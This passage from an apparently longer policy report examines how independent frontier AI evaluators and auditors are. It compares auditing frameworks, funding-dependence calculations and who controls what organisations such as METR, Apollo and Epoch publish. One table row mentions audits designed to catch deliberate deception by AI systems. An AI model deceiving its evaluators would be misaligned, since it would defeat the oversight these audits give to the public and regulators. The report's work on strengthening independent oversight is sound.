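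*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, adapts many of these rules to AI. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to head policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. AVERI endorsed the bill that became the Illinois audit law, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Epoch AI and Fathom, so the rules come partly from people whose organisations they might govern or benefit.

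Under the main financial rules in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a lead auditor should own no direct equity in the developer, and everyone else on the team should disclose any they hold. An audit firm should also avoid depending materially on one client. Other professions usually limit one client's share to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but the paper adopts neither figure because the market has so few large developers that a higher limit may be necessary.

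It also makes the rules stricter as an audit claims to provide more confidence. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the audit involves | Rough cost | Independence rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks of testing, with heavy reliance on what the developer says | $300,000–$600,000 | Standard disclosure of conflicts |
| AAL-2 | Months of work, based mostly on direct evidence | $1 million or more | Cooling-off periods, varied sources of revenue and disclosed terms |
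| AAL-3 | Full access and monitoring over several years | Several million dollars a year | Payment from someone other than the developer |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that could catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year | Several audit teams, probably with government involvement |

AAL-1 was the highest level evaluators were reaching at the time, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 were, according to the paper, not yet feasible. The rule that someone other than the developer must pay therefore applied only to audits that were not yet feasible.

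The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, applies to individual evaluations. METR, Transluce, SecureBio and five other organisations founded the forum in December 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) summarises the standard's main conditions. An evaluator must be able to put its own questions to the model and, ideally, examine the model's internal workings. It needs enough time and computing power for a thorough assessment, and it should decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results.

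AEF-1 also bars payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Kalkar and colleagues describe a recusal rule for people who own equity in the developer or whose immediate family does. The rule covers evaluators, not their funders, so it would not apply to the marriage between Holden Karnofsky, the former head of the largest funder in AI safety, and Anthropic's president.

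The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies instead to developers, who can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of its safety and security chapter, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires signatories to use "adequately qualified independent external evaluators". To qualify, evaluators need relevant expertise and good information security, and must agree to protect confidential material. These conditions protect the developer and the quality of the work, but do not measure how much of an evaluator's income comes from the developer.

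The code also lets a signatory go without an external evaluator if it has made reasonable efforts to find one and failed. This prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking every new model. It also gives developers less reason to help the evaluation field grow, since the shortage can excuse them from outside testing.

### Gaps in the tests

| Test | What it mainly examines | What it leaves open |
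|---|---|---|
| Annex III | Independence from business and a mandate from national groups | How much company money is too much |
| WHO framework | Company influence through money, governance or other means | Where the line falls in a mixed organisation |
| US auditor rules | Shareholdings, contingent fees and other services | How far a firm may rely on one client |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Equity, reliance on one client and depth of access | What the fee limit should be |
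| AEF-1 | Access, resources, control of methods and conflicts of interest | Whether an evaluator can get access in the first place |
| EU code of practice | Evaluators' expertise and security | How much payment is compatible with independence |

None of the six tests disqualifies an organisation simply because companies founded it, although a WHO official could take the founders into account. But founders can still influence evaluations after they leave the board. If the companies wrote the grading standard, later evaluators may be fully independent and still apply the companies' idea of an acceptable answer.

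Ideology is harder to test for. An evaluator whose staff all expect AI to cause a catastrophe could pass every financial test, and so could one whose staff find the idea absurd. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence but offers no way to measure either belief. As a partial remedy, Kalkar and colleagues propose that lawmakers decide which risks need independent checks. This would keep an evaluator's beliefs from affecting which risks the law covers, though they could still affect how it tests for those risks.

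Access depends on resources as well as a developer's permission. Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 assumes an evaluator has enough access for someone to assess its work. They examined 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes, recording who designed each test and who controlled the computers, data, money and models it needed. Evaluators who controlled the design but not these resources were at most partly independent.

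In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and Britain, for example, Kenyan researchers wrote new tests on fraud and impersonation and translated material into Kiswahili. They were credited as co-authors, but there is no record of Kenya running the models, and it is unclear whether the researchers could have repeated the tests without help. This kind of dependence can arise without a developer paying or pressuring anyone.

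### Calculating dependence on one developer

Whether an organisation meets a 15% limit depends on what one counts. Suppose a non-profit evaluator has an income of $10 million. One developer pays it $1.2 million in fees and also gives it free use of models that would otherwise have cost $0.5 million. The developer's share is 12% if only the fees count, but over 15% if the free use counts too.

On fees alone, the developer supplies 12% of the evaluator's income:

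1.2 ÷ 10 = 12%

Free use is also a resource, so it can be added both to what the developer gives and to the evaluator's total:

(1.2 + 0.5) ÷ (10 + 0.5) = 1.7 ÷ 10.5 ≈ 16.2%

The evaluator passes a 15% limit under the first rule and fails it under the second, although its relationship with the developer is the same under both. It would fail a 10% limit under either rule.

The value of the free use is also open to argument. The evaluator exceeds the 15% threshold once the free use is worth more than about $353,000. It could say that it would have bought only $300,000 worth at full price and used the models more because they were free. Its dependence would then be 1.5 ÷ 10.3, or 14.6%, and it would pass. A rule that counted free services would therefore need to specify the price at which to value them, probably the one ordinary customers pay.

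Whether a funder's share is measured against fees or total income can matter even more. The limits that *Frontier AI Auditing* cites are shares of a firm's annual fees. The distinction makes little difference for an accounting firm, which earns nearly all its income from fees, but a non-profit evaluator may get most of its income from grants. If an evaluator receives $7 million in grants and $3 million in fees, and a developer pays $1.2 million of those fees, that payment is 40% of the evaluator's fees but 12% of its total income.

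| What is counted | Calculation ($ million) | Dependence | Within 15%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees as a share of all income | 1.2 ÷ 10 | 12% | Yes |
| Fees and free use, at $0.3 million | 1.5 ÷ 10.3 | 14.6% | Yes |
| Fees and free use, at $0.5 million | 1.7 ÷ 10.5 | 16.2% | No |
| Fees as a share of all fees | 1.2 ÷ 3 | 40% | No |

For a non-profit, the share of all resources is the better measure, because grants help it withstand the loss of a client. The 40% figure would be the same for an evaluator with $7 million in grants as for one with none. Free services belong in the sum because, if the developer ended the relationship, the evaluator would lose $1.2 million in income and need another $0.5 million to keep using the models.

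How easily a funder can withdraw its support also matters, and the percentage of funding it provides doesn't measure this. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control because it lasts for the funded period, but treat a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. By that reasoning, $0.5 million in credits that a developer can cancel at any time creates more pressure than a $0.5 million grant with three years left.

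A limit on each client would also miss dependence on the industry as a whole. If the other $1.8 million in fees came from two more developers paying $0.9 million each, every developer would be under 15% on fees alone, but together they would supply 30% of the evaluator's income. The limit wouldn't reveal a dominant donor either, since the $7 million in grants could all come from one foundation with close ties to a developer.

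### The organisations compared

The table applies the five questions from the start to the main AI organisations discussed so far. "Unknown" means that the public accounts described above do not settle the question.

| Organisation | Founder | Who pays | Who governs | Who controls publication | Self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | OpenAI's lawyers formed its committee | OpenAI; amount unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Community-led effort |
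| Youth AI Safety Institute | Common Sense Media | Philanthropists, two companies and the OpenAI Foundation; shares unknown | Common Sense Media; advisers' powers unknown | The institute, after companies check facts | Independent |
| Partnership on AI | Six companies, with non-profits recruited to the board | Companies 53%; each company's share unknown | Equal numbers of company and non-profit directors | The organisation; partners have no veto | Multi-stakeholder non-profit |
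| MLCommons | Mostly companies | Mostly member companies; shares unknown | First board mostly from companies | MLCommons; any company veto unknown | Engineering consortium |
| Frontier Model Forum | Four developers | Member companies | Member companies | Approval process unknown | Industry-supported non-profit |
| JTC 21, the European AI standards committee | CEN and CENELEC | Mostly the experts or their employers | National standards bodies | National bodies vote; minutes secret | Standards committee |
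| Epoch AI | Researchers | Mostly one philanthropic funder; company payments unknown | Its own board | Epoch for its test results; OpenAI controls sharing of most FrontierMath problems | Non-profit research institute |
| METR | A former OpenAI researcher | Philanthropists and public bodies; value of free model use unknown | Its own board | METR, after developers' redactions | Non-profit research organisation |
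| Apollo Research | Researchers | Shares unknown | Unknown | Apollo, after OpenAI's redactions | AI safety research organisation |
| Auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Varies | The developer | Varies | The developer posts a summary; officials can read the report | Independent auditors |

Funding is the most common gap in what these organisations disclose. Most name at least some funders, but outsiders cannot calculate what share of any established organisation's income comes from a single developer. A 15% limit would therefore be impossible to enforce on most of them until they published more.

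They also rely on developers for things other than money. METR and Apollo need access to unreleased models, MLCommons and JTC 21 need engineers who know how the systems work, and Epoch needs companies to let it test their models. The Youth AI Safety Institute needs the least non-financial help because it tests products through ordinary consumer accounts.

An organisation's founders are a poor guide to who controls its results. Companies dominated the first board of MLCommons, but developers could not see the official test prompts for its benchmark before the launch tests. MINT Research quotes three Google DeepMind researchers on a more recent arrangement for the same benchmark, under which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". No company founded Epoch, but OpenAI owned most of the problems in its mathematics benchmark.

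Under the WHO's definitions, the Frontier Model Forum is a private-sector entity because companies govern it and it represents them. The coalition would probably be one too, given who formed and funded it. METR would probably count as an NGO. The Partnership on AI is the hardest to classify, because companies hold half its board seats and provide about half its money.

The Partnership would be ineligible to represent consumers under Annex III because half its directors come from the businesses it would have to be independent of, though the other half come from non-profits. This would be a reason not to give it a place reserved for consumers, but it does not make its guidance on AI wrong.

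METR is the clearest example of why one test is not enough. It refuses company money, so it passes the fee limits. But during the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research could not question the model involved, and open-ended questioning is the minimum access under AEF-1. AEF-1 may not strictly apply, because this was an incident investigation rather than an ordinary evaluation. Still, an evaluator can be financially independent of a company and unable to see what it needs. In Illinois, by contrast, the developer will pay all of an auditor's fees for an audit, but the law will entitle the auditor to the developer's files.

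### Would strict tests leave any qualified evaluators?

The most practical objection to strict tests is that few people would pass them. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that specialised non-profits and government-backed institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees working on the safety of the most advanced AI. It put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo's at about 15 to 20. Many experts own shares in a developer they used to work for, and if the company is private, they may be unable to sell quickly.

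Fee limits create a similar problem. An auditor whose clients all paid the same fee would need at least seven of them to keep each at or below 15% of its income, and ten under a 10% limit. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of outside testing covered only eight developers, so an auditor that specialised in such companies would have to win nearly all of them to meet even the 15% limit. One AAL-2 audit, at about $1 million, would supply about a third of the income of an evaluator with a $3 million budget. Strict limits could therefore favour large consultancies, which have enough other clients that any one developer is a small share of their revenue, although they may hope to sell those developers other services.

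The objection is strongest against rules that exclude people, such as bans on equity and long cooling-off periods. It is much weaker against rules about contracts, such as a ban on contingent fees, a right for evaluators to publish unfavourable findings, or a requirement to disclose what they are paid, because these don't disqualify any experts. If an evaluator cannot get these terms, the obstacle is its client rather than a shortage of experts.

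Some evaluators already follow such rules voluntarily. SecureBio, which tests whether AI could help someone cause a biological disaster, asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments and takes no money for others. In each public report, it discloses whether it received funding, and it says when it had too little access to judge a model properly. These disclosures let readers judge each report separately, but they would not satisfy someone who wanted evaluators to take no company money.

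*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that people with conflicts of interest, such as someone who recently left a developer, could work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions while an unconflicted lead auditor took responsibility for the conclusions. For example, an engineer who had helped to build a monitoring system at OpenAI might explain how such systems fail, but would not decide whether OpenAI's was adequate. The paper acknowledges that the lead auditor could become a front for a subcontractor who did all the real work. It suggests making lead auditors sign their findings, which it says has improved results in financial auditing.

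Another approach is to inspect the evaluator's work as well as its ties. Kalkar and colleagues want the body that recognises evaluators to review a random sample of assessments, the most important ones, and any that attract credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusion was unsupported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and serious or repeated failures would bar it from new work. Such reviews could catch a lenient evaluator that had no financial conflict, but they would need experts from the same small pool as the evaluators.

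That pool can grow, because accounting firms, law firms and computer security testing companies already have staff who are used to handling confidential material and could work with AI specialists. Partnership on AI has recommended professional standards, public registers, a way to discipline members and a shared list of the skills that AI assessors need. These measures would help a buyer find a competent assessor, but they would do less to establish independence unless the registers also listed clients and funders.

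Scarcity is a good reason to phase in bans on people and to allow exceptions that are disclosed to readers, but not to let a developer control what an evaluator publishes. Each exception should have an end date, or evaluators and developers will have little reason to create alternatives.

### Does disclosure change anything?

Some critics think disclosure is too weak to matter, because the conflict remains and the reader has to correct for it. An experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005 supports them. Volunteers guessed how much money was in a jar of coins, with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Those who had to disclose this gave even higher estimates, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. Volunteers who were told of the conflict adjusted for it, but not by enough,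 and did worse than those who were not told.

Guessers in that experiment had no good way to check the advice. Similarly, a parent who reads a chatbot's rating can only trust it or ignore it. Expert readers can do more with a disclosure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda whose authors declared conflicts of interest, went through peer review at the research organisation RAND. Reviewers received the full disclosure statement and had to consider whether the interviews, workshops or scoring could have favoured the people with conflicts. They could also ask for a different scoring method. According to the paper, research shows that reviewers examine methods and conclusions more closely when they are told about conflicts.

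Disclosure also matters to people deciding whether to cooperate. Some groups left or stayed out of the Californian coalition once they knew who was behind it, without having to estimate how biased it was.

Disclosure is more useful when it includes amounts and terms. If the evaluator in the earlier example published that it received $1.2 million in fees and $0.5 million in free use, and whether the developer could withdraw either early, a regulator could apply a 15% limit under either counting rule.

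Disclosure cannot restore a finding that a developer has removed, or pay for a test that nobody commissioned. Those problems need rules on publication and money that the developer does not control, such as the pooled funds that Koivula and Tlaie and others have proposed. The administrators of a pooled fund would still need to know which evaluators already had ties to a developer before assigning them work.
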